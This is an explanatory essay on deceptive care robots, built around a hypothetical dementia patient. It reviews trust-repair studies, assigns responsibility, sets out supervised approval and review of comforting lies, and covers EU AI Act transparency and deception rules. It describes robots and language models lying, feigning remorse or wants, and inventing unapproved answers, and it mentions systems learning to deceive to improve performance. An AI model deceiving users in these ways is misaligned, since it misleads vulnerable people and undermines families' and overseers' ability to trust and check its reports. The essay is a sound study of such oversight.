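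Echo's most successful repair, the claim that it had pressed the wrong button, was itself a lie, because the experimenters had programmed every version of the robot to break the promise. Sebo and colleagues urge caution about repairs that rely on deception, noting that in research by Kim and colleagues, people who denied a breach of integrity and were later exposed lost even more trust than if they had apologised. Such a lie is easy to expose when a home robot keeps a record of what it has said.

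### Reasons for deceiving

A robot that admits a deliberate deception can still give its reasons. *Using Justifications to Mitigate Loss in Human Trust* (Rosero, 2023) tested whether such justifications help when robots break social norms or deceive. In this study, the 1,565-person one in the review by Esposito and colleagues, robots justified their actions by what they "wanted", and trust was measured with the MDMT. According to the review, these justifications reduced moral blame and softened the loss of moral trust, even when people disagreed with the robot's decision.

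The review gives no effect sizes for this study, so it is unclear how much trust a justification preserves. Esposito and colleagues also count a robot's claim to "want" something as deception about its own state. If Maria's robot said, "I wanted your mother to feel safe", it would be excusing a false statement with a feigned motive. The daughter would also learn nothing about the people who decided the robot should lie.

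A robot can justify its actions without mentioning its own wants. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* distinguishes explaining why a robot acted from justifying the action, which also means naming the norm or value it upheld. For example, a robot that says "My program gives that answer when she is upset" is only explaining itself, while one that says "The care team put her peace of mind ahead of accuracy" is giving a justification. In three experiments with 3,596 people, justifications reduced disapproval and restored trustworthiness more than explanations alone. The experiments involved conflicts between norms, such as having to break one rule to keep another, and not lying specifically.

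A newer experiment is less encouraging about explanations for deliberate acts. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants in a simulated military mission followed a virtual human or robot that warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error restored the partner's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, but admitting a deliberate choice restored only its perceived ability. The results did not differ between human and robot partners.

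One difference between these studies may be whose interests the reason served. Kox's partner had put the mission ahead of its teammate's safety, so an accurate explanation gave the teammate little reason to think it benevolent. A robot that lied to spare Maria distress has a better reason to offer, but one that filmed her to improve the company's products does not. Explaining that purpose could make her daughter trust the company even less. The explanation would not be at fault, because the daughter would have learned whose interests the camera served.

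### "I feel terrible"

A robot that apologises for a lie by saying "I feel terrible about lying to you" deceives the person again. The sentence belongs at level 3 of Babel and colleagues' four-level scale because it claims emotion. They discuss a cleaning robot that appealed for sympathy to get people to move, saying, "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." After a lie, a similar plea might persuade someone to drop a justified complaint.

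Danaher might defend the robot's claim that it feels terrible, since on his view consistent behaviour is the only evidence of feeling that anyone has. But remorse shows in what someone does after apologising, and a robot that says it feels terrible and then repeats the lie is not behaving consistently. If its makers have removed the lie, they can say so, and the robot's claim to feel terrible does nothing more to protect the daughter.

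"I'm sorry" is harder to classify because people often say it as a courtesy. A shopkeeper who says it about a late delivery may feel no remorse. The phrase does little harm if the robot then says what happened, and most people would notice if it were missing. In the driving simulation, it misled people because the robot said nothing else.

Designers probably lose little by leaving emotion out of a robot's apology. The emotional apology was not notably more effective in the driving simulation, and in the 2025 experiment with expressive apologies, people's feelings recovered better than their confidence in the robot.

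Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies, and they suggest that robots should assess this trait to keep people cooperating. Such an assessment could help a robot choose useful words after an error, but after a deception it would help a company find the customers who are easiest to win back. Those customers may already be the most prone to overtrust.

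### When a repair deserves to work

People may also lose more trust in a robot than its lie warrants. If Maria's daughter stops believing the robot's accurate reports about the pills, she may give her mother a second dose. Telling her truthfully that the reports come from a sensor in the dispenser, and that the robot's answer about Steven did not affect the sensor, would restore warranted trust. If she misheard a television programme and thought the robot was speaking, the robot can honestly deny making the remark, and should.

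A robot can apologise even if nothing has changed. Suppose the daughter thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has stopped the secret filming. The table uses assumed figures to show how different kinds of evidence should affect her estimate.

| What she learns | Chance of this if the filming has stopped | Chance if it continues | Her new estimate that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot apologises | 100% | 100% | 50% |
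| The company volunteers a full account | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| An independent engineer finds no recording | 95% | 10% | 90% |

Each new estimate is the second column divided by the sum of the second and third columns, because she began with even odds. The apology leaves her estimate unchanged because every robot would make it. The full account is useful evidence if companies that are still filming are less willing to give one. The inspection is better evidence because it depends least on what those who deceived her say.

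After a robot deceives someone, the company can remove a line from its script or disconnect a camera and let someone else check the change. A person who has lied can't prove they have reformed in this way. To test a way of repairing trust, researchers could have two robots deceive people, correct only one of them, and see which one people rely on afterwards. A good repair would raise trust in the corrected robot and leave people wary of the other. If it raised trust in both equally, it would be persuading people to trust a robot whether or not it had been corrected.

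### What to tell Maria's daughter

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six parts that an apology can include. They are a useful starting point for repairing trust honestly, though some should come from a person instead of the robot.

| Part of the apology | An honest version after secret filming |
|---|---|
| Regret | A person at the company expresses it |
| Explanation | What the camera recorded, for how long, for what purpose and who has seen it |
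| Responsibility | Who chose the setting and who approved it |
| Offer of repair | Deleting the video, refunding the family and letting them return the robot |
| Promise | Only changes that someone outside the company can check |
| Request for forgiveness | Left out |

Asking for forgiveness puts pressure on someone who may have no other help in the evenings. People can also feel bound to a robot that has treated them badly. In the shooting game, 20 players said they had promised not to freeze Echo, and 90% of them never froze it, even though Echo had broken its own promise, compared with 52% of the other players. The players who made promises may have been more trusting by nature, but a company should still not exploit that sense of obligation.

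The six parts leave out something the daughter urgently needs to know, which is how far the deception went. She has found one false answer and one camera, and cannot tell whether there are others. After the lie about Steven, an honest statement from the company might read:

> The robot told Maria on 23 evenings that Steven was coming home. This was untrue. We set it to say so when she was upset, and we should have asked you first. We have checked its other answers about the family and found no more false ones. You can read everything it has said to her. We have switched this answer off until the family decides what it should say.

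Every sentence in this statement has to be true, including the one about checking. If the company has not yet checked, it should say when it will.

The robot may have to respond before anyone at the company can. It could tell the daughter, "What I told your mother was untrue. The company that runs me chose that answer, and I have asked them to call you." This admits the lie and identifies who is responsible without claiming any feelings. If the robot has no record of why it gave an answer, it should say so rather than invent a plausible reason. It should also give any safety warning before the daughter next relies on it. For example, if its report about the pills is in doubt, it should tell her without waiting for the company to call.

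Where the robot explains itself also matters. If the daughter challenges it in the living room and it admits everything, Maria would learn that Steven is dead. The robot could offer to answer in the kitchen or send the explanation to the daughter's phone. This would delay the truth by a minute or two without the robot saying anything false.

An honest account may also start a family argument. If Maria's son had approved the lie, the company could not truthfully take all the blame, and leaving him out would mislead his sister about who made the decision. Before he approves any deception, the company should tell him that it will disclose his part to his sister if she asks. It should also give the neighbours and nurses whom the robot filmed an explanation and the chance to have those recordings deleted.

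An apology or explanation can do little to repair what happened to Maria. She would forget an apology within minutes, and explaining the lie would tell her the news the robot had kept from her. The company can still delete the video of her, and her family, now knowing the facts, can reconsider how the robot should answer when she asks about Steven.

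## Oversight by operators, standards bodies and law

Once Maria's family have decided how the robot should answer her, someone has to check that it follows their decision. This oversight only works if everyone knows who is responsible for the robot when something goes wrong.

### Who answers for a robot's lie

Sætra draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes to argue that some human is always responsible for what a robot does. A robot may act as an "artificial person", but a natural person is the author of its actions. Sætra makes no exception for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, because people chose to design them that way.

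Sharkey and Sharkey apply the same reasoning to robots that came to deceive without anyone programming them to. In a 2007 experiment by Floreano and colleagues, robots evolved to send misleading signals to other robots. But the researchers had chosen the robots' situation, designed the evolutionary process and set the goal it rewarded.

A robot cannot pay compensation, lose a contract or decide to do better, so if Maria's daughter blames only the robot, as many of Rosero's readers did, the people who could change it have little reason to.

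Dividing responsibility among those people is harder. Intent is a poor guide, since a toy's designers may only have wanted to entertain. Sharkey and Sharkey would hold developers, programmers and sellers partly responsible for any harmful deception they should have foreseen. They mention Cozmo, a small robot marketed as having "real emotions". They think users also contribute to the deception, but doubt that people have much choice about seeing a needy, animated machine as alive.

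| Who | What they control in Maria's home | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The voice, the camera, the standard answers and the updates | Deception they built in or should have foreseen |
| Seller | Advertisements and demonstrations | Exaggerated claims about what the robot feels or can do |
| Care provider | Which functions are on, and how staff use them | Deception that nobody approved or supervised |
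| Family | What the robot knows about Steven, and the settings at home | The instructions they gave, and what they hid from visitors |

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides duties between "providers" and "deployers". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer decides what to use the system for and how, even if it has no technical control over the system. An agency that sends a care robot to a client is therefore a deployer, but its individual nurses are not.

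If Maria's son sets up the robot for purely personal reasons, the Act gives him no deployer's duties, even though he is the person most likely to ask for the lie about Steven. The maker keeps its duties, but any check on the son has to come from the rest of the family, the doctor or the agency.

### From request to review

A care agency could supervise an approved lie in six steps:

1. **Request.** A carer or relative writes down the false belief, the reason for it and the honest alternatives they have tried.
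2. **Authorisation.** People who know Maria approve the exact words, the circumstances and an end date.
3. **Setting up.** A technician enters the answer and tests that the robot gives it only to Maria and only in those circumstances.
4. **Recording.** The robot logs each use, and a carer adds what Maria did next.
5. **Review.** Someone who did not approve the lie reads the log every week and talks to the people who were there.
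6. **Stopping.** Any carer or relative can switch the answer off at once, but only the people who authorised it can switch it back on.

The agency should not authorise the lie on its own, because it benefits when a calmer client needs less staff time. The maker has a similar conflict of interest if families keep paying for a robot that seems to soothe people. Maria's doctor and her legal representative are better placed to decide, although a representative who is a relative can also have mixed motives.

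The switch that stops the robot's lie must leave the pill reminders running. The robot also needs something else to say when Maria next asks about Steven, such as an offer to look at photographs or to call her daughter. Carers may hesitate to use the switch if the robot has no other reply.

The record below is an invented example. It uses an answer from *Care That Matters*, in which nursing-home staff told a resident that her husband was at the cottage.

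| Entry | Illustrative record |
|---|---|
| Approved answer | "Steven is at the cottage tonight." |
| Purpose | To settle Maria when his absence distresses her |
| Conditions | Only Maria, only at home, and only after two attempts to change the subject |
| Never covers | Medicines, money, recording or who is operating the robot |
| Authorised by | Maria's doctor and her son, who is her legal representative, on 2 November; ends 30 November |
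| Objections | Her daughter disagrees but accepts a four-week trial |
| Use | 9 November, 19:42. Maria asked for Steven three times. The robot suggested photographs, then music, then gave the approved answer |
| What happened next | Maria sat down. At 20:10 she began packing a bag to join him |
| Review | 10 November, by a nurse from another team, who switched the answer off because it gave Maria a reason to leave |
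| Family informed | Son and daughter, 10 November |

If the log had ended at 19:45, a reviewer would have thought this lie had succeeded. The entry about what happened next is the most useful to the reviewer, but the robot may not be able to provide it. Recording the daughter's objection also helps, because nobody can later tell her the whole family agreed.

Such a log contains some of Maria's most private moments. Filming her to check that the robot lied only as approved would bring back the camera her family objected to. The time, the words spoken and a carer's note are usually enough, and the agency should delete them after a set period.

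The log also omits any falsehood that the robot does not register as one, so the reviewer has to read some of its ordinary speech too. Suppose the robot makes 50 statements a day, or 1,500 a month, and the reviewer reads a random tenth of them. The chance of finding at least one unapproved lie is 1 − 0.9^*n*, where *n* is the number of such lies told that month.

| Unapproved lies in a month | Chance that the reviewer reads at least one |
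|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 23 | 91% |

Sampling therefore finds habits well but often misses single lies. One false statement about a pill could be dangerous, so the reviewer should read everything the robot says about medicines and sample the rest. The reviewer also has to know the facts, because a nurse who has never heard of Steven would see nothing wrong with "he will be home soon".

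### When nobody wrote the false statement

These steps assume that the robot follows a script. A robot that uses a language model, a program that composes text from patterns it learned from a vast amount of writing, may answer Maria's question differently each time. Her doctor then can't approve the exact wording in advance, and if the answer is false, perhaps nobody chose it.

*See You Later, Alligator* (2025) describes people chatting with a robot run by a language model. One participant asked whether it was the robot they had seen when walking past another building, and it replied, "Yes, that's likely me." Some participants felt obliged to respond to the robot, and one praised its empathy after telling it about some misplaced holiday photographs. The researchers recommend that others running such studies seek ethics approval for possible deception, warn participants beforehand or at least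 explain afterwards, and advise them to verify anything the robot told them.

If Maria's robot made up an answer about Steven, it may have done so because the agency had instructed it to keep her calm, or because the model didn't have the record of his death. The agency would need to change the instruction in the first case and supply the missing record in the second. Because the robot's answer would be the same in both cases, the log has to include the model's version, its instructions and the information it had at the time.

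Her family can still approve limits instead of a script. The robot could give fixed answers on the subjects that matter most and use the model for small talk about music or the weather. A second program could check each sentence against a list of known facts before the robot says it. That would catch "Steven is on his way" if the list included his death, but it would probably allow a true but misleading answer such as "Steven always loved this time of evening".

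Testing before use can miss occasional unapproved answers. If a robot gives an unapproved answer 3% of the time when asked about Steven, a technician who asks 100 times still has about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). If Maria asked three times every evening, the same robot would give her two or three unapproved answers a month. The technician would also have to repeat the test after every update to the model.

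Another possibility is to let a language model decide when a lie is justified. *What Should a Robot Do?* (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared the advice of six language models with the views of 82 people surveyed in February 2023. The scenarios, about sorting pills, learning to swim and playing a board game, came from *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*. The human answers probably did too, because several researchers worked on both papers and one of the surveys in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* has the same date and number of people.

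The researchers put the scenarios to the models in October 2023. People and models nearly always opposed lying about pills or swimming. The exception was GPT-3.5, which allowed the swimming lie in the version where the child was calm and the robot confident. Claude declined to give a yes or no about swimming, and Cohere's model Coral declined to answer anything.

People and the models disagreed more about games. People were more willing to let the robot play badly so that a learner could win, especially a frustrated one, while most of the models' answers favored fair play. GPT-4's answers came closest to the human majority, differing in two cases. Both were about losing on purpose after a child's bad move, which only 54% and 52% of people had opposed. With 82 respondents, three or four changed answers would have reversed either result, so matching the majority means little in those two cases.

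Rogers and colleagues also write that most people thought it always acceptable to let an older adult win, but their own figure is 39%. Another 32% said it depended on the situation.

Each of the six models, all from 2023, answered each scenario only once. The answers were also advice about an imaginary robot. A model that recommends honesty about pills may still say something false when it has to comfort someone, and finding out would require recordings of its conversations.

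Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that models stricter than people might make robots safer, but worry that a robot that doesn't understand harmless pretence could put people off or do unintended harm. For a supervised care robot, being too strict is better than being too lenient, because the family can approve exceptions in advance rather than discover afterwards the ones the robot made on its own.

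### The European duty to reveal a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Amendments that year postponed some other duties but not this one, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

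The duty covers physical robots, and the European Commission's examples include humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic companion pets. Providers do not have to tell people what is already obvious, and visible mechanical parts make a robot's nature more obvious. But this exception does not cover a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal. Providers also cannot rely on it when the likely users include children, older people or people with cognitive disabilities who may find the robot's nature less obvious.

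A clause in the terms and conditions or a vague label such as "assistant" does not satisfy the duty to disclose. One clear notice before first use is enough in most cases. For vulnerable users, and for companions that people may become attached to, the Commission expects periodic reminders. The robot must also disclose its nature when someone asks about it or seems confused.

Disclosure when Maria asks suits her better than a timed reminder, because it comes when she wants to know. But it could upset someone who has been happily nursing a robot cat, and it takes the decision away from carers who would rather not correct her.

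Article 50(1) does not cover benevolent lies about anything other than whether the robot is an AI system. The robot could announce that it is an AI system, falsely tell Maria that Steven will be home soon, and still comply. It also does not require a company to disclose that a person is operating the robot, since the article's purpose is to tell people when they are interacting with a machine. The duty may not apply at all to a robot that only plays back fixed sentences, because the Commission does not count simple rule-based replies as AI.

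The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act itself is enforceable, and breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act Update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

### The European ban on harmful deception

Article 5(1)(a) of the same Act bans some deception outright. It has applied since 2 February 2025, as Germany's network regulator notes on its page Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days later, set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

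- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have;
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

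The ban can cover deception that nobody intended. The European Commission notes that a system may learn to deceive because doing so improves its performance. A language model's occasional made-up answers will often fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. But this leniency is meant for systems kept out of sensitive settings such as healthcare, so the maker of a care robot could not rely on it.

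The ban has no exception for physical robots or good intentions. One of the Commission's examples is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes users into dangerous amounts of exercise, which could break the ban even if its provider only wanted to improve their health. Most benevolent lies fall outside the ban because it requires significant harm. The table applies this requirement to Maria. Its verdicts are interpretations, since authorities have to judge each case on its facts.

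| What the robot says | What Maria does | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Steven will be home soon" | Sits down and watches television | Probably not, because there is no significant harm |
| The same | Waits at the window in distress every night | Possibly, because frequent distress counts for more, as does her vulnerability |
| The same | Goes out in winter to meet him, as she has before | Quite possibly, because the danger was serious and foreseeable |
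| "You haven't had your pills yet", when she has | Takes a second dose | Probably, if the falsehood counts as a deceptive technique |

A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. The Commission's examples include a robot that forces older people into activities, seriously damaging their mental health, and a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

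The Commission mainly discusses physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. If Maria's daughter merely stops trusting the robot after discovering a harmless lie, the ban does little for her. Like any affected person, she can still complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble describes additions to Article 5 concerning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These additions do not address comforting lies or feigned affection.

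Other European laws fill some of the gaps. Data protection law applies to the video of Maria, and consumer law forbids sellers from misleading buyers about a product's main characteristics. An advertisement claiming that a robot has real emotions would be easier to challenge under consumer law, which does not require significant harm, than as a harmful AI technique.

### Companion laws and voluntary standards

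US states have so far written their rules mainly with chatbots in mind. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion was human, and extra reminders for users known to be minors. Both laws also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

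These laws define a companion largely by whether it can sustain a humanlike relationship, so they could cover a talking robot even though it has a body. California exempts some voice-controlled speakers and assistants that do not sustain relationships. Neither law prohibits a companion from telling someone a kind lie about their husband.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published for comment draft measures on humanlike AI services that came closer to covering Maria's situation. The draft would have barred providers from simulating older users' relatives for them. That would have ruled out a robot that spoke to Maria in Steven's voice, but not necessarily one that said he was on his way.

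Three voluntary standards deal with design more directly:

- **BS 8611**, from the British Standards Institution, asks designers to look for ethical hazards as they would for physical ones, assess the risk and reduce it. Deception and loss of trust are among the hazards.
- **IEEE 7001**, from an international engineering body, sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At the higher levels, a user can ask the robot why it did something.
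- **IEEE 7014** covers systems that simulate empathy, and so bears on a robot that says it enjoys Maria's company.

Before selling the robot, a company that followed BS 8611 would have to consider whether the robot's smile could mislead someone with dementia. If the robot met IEEE 7001, Maria's daughter might learn from it why it had said that Steven was coming. But a standard can help her only if the company adopts it or a care provider makes it a condition of purchase.

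### The case for putting the burden on makers

Sharkey and Sharkey want stronger protection than voluntary standards offer. They would make manufacturers and sellers prove that a robot causes no psychological harm and does not infringe human rights, much as drug companies must provide evidence about a medicine. They would also ban uses involving babies, young children or vulnerable older people until there was convincing evidence of benefit.

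Another proposal is a quality mark for robots that pass a set of ethical checks. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics piloted a framework for one, based on eight principles including privacy, accountability, transparency and wellbeing. Further laws could stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to sell them things, and require companies to be explicit about sharing what a robot hears.

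They are not convinced by two other remedies that the roboticist Matthias Scheutz suggested. Constant reminders that a robot has no emotions might not prevent attachment, and could spoil the comfort that a robot pet gives. Programming a robot with a sense of morality is unlikely to work soon, because existing attempts apply only in narrow situations. Their doubt about reminders now also applies to European policy, because the European Commission expects periodic reminders for the same vulnerable users.

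Broad rules against deception could block useful cases. The rehabilitation robot that understates a patient's force misleads people who may well be vulnerable, but a ban on all deception would end a helpful therapy. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that preventing every deception may be undesirable, and their proposal could allow this one. The robot's makers could compare patients' recovery with and without the false reading and submit the results.

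The objection to a default ban is stronger where evidence is hard to collect. Proving that a companion robot does no harm over five years would require people to live with one for five years, which the ban would prevent. Small companies might give up, and families would lose robots that could have helped them. Regulators could allow supervised trials in a limited number of homes and extend permission as results came in.

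Another weakness of the comparison with medicines is that a software update can change what a robot says after approval, while a pill stays the same. Approval would have to lapse after significant changes or depend on continued checks like those an agency's reviewer makes.

Evidence that a robot helps people could also hide the fact that it deceives them. If lonely people feel better because they believe a robot loves them, the most convincing robot will score best in a trial that measures only wellbeing. Regulators should ask makers to report not only users' mood but also what users believe about the robot, who else they see and what they entrust to it.

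With such evidence, a default ban makes sense for robots that lie to people with dementia or gather their secrets. A ban would be excessive for a toy that says it is happy to play, because this claim does little harm unless a child relies on the toy for care or advice.

### Does oversight protect trust?

The European disclosure duty is four months old, too recent to show how it affects people's trust in robots. Its stated aims include helping people to calibrate their trust and avoid relying too much on AI. The experiments with children give some reason to doubt that it will achieve these aims, because they found that disclosure can lower trust but did not show that it makes trust more accurate.

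Those experiments, like the ones on lying and apologies, varied what a robot said or what people knew about it, but not whether anyone supervised it. A trial could place the same robot with two groups of families and give only one group an independent reviewer and a switch to stop approved lies. Researchers would count the unapproved lies in both groups and measure how soon someone stopped them and how often families relied on the robot's true and false reports.

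A quality mark needs a similar test because it could cause overtrust. Maria's daughter might see the mark and stop checking the pill reports, even though the assessors had examined only privacy, and only in an older version of the software. Researchers could show one group a marked robot and another group an unmarked one, have both robots start making mistakes, and compare how long each group takes to notice.
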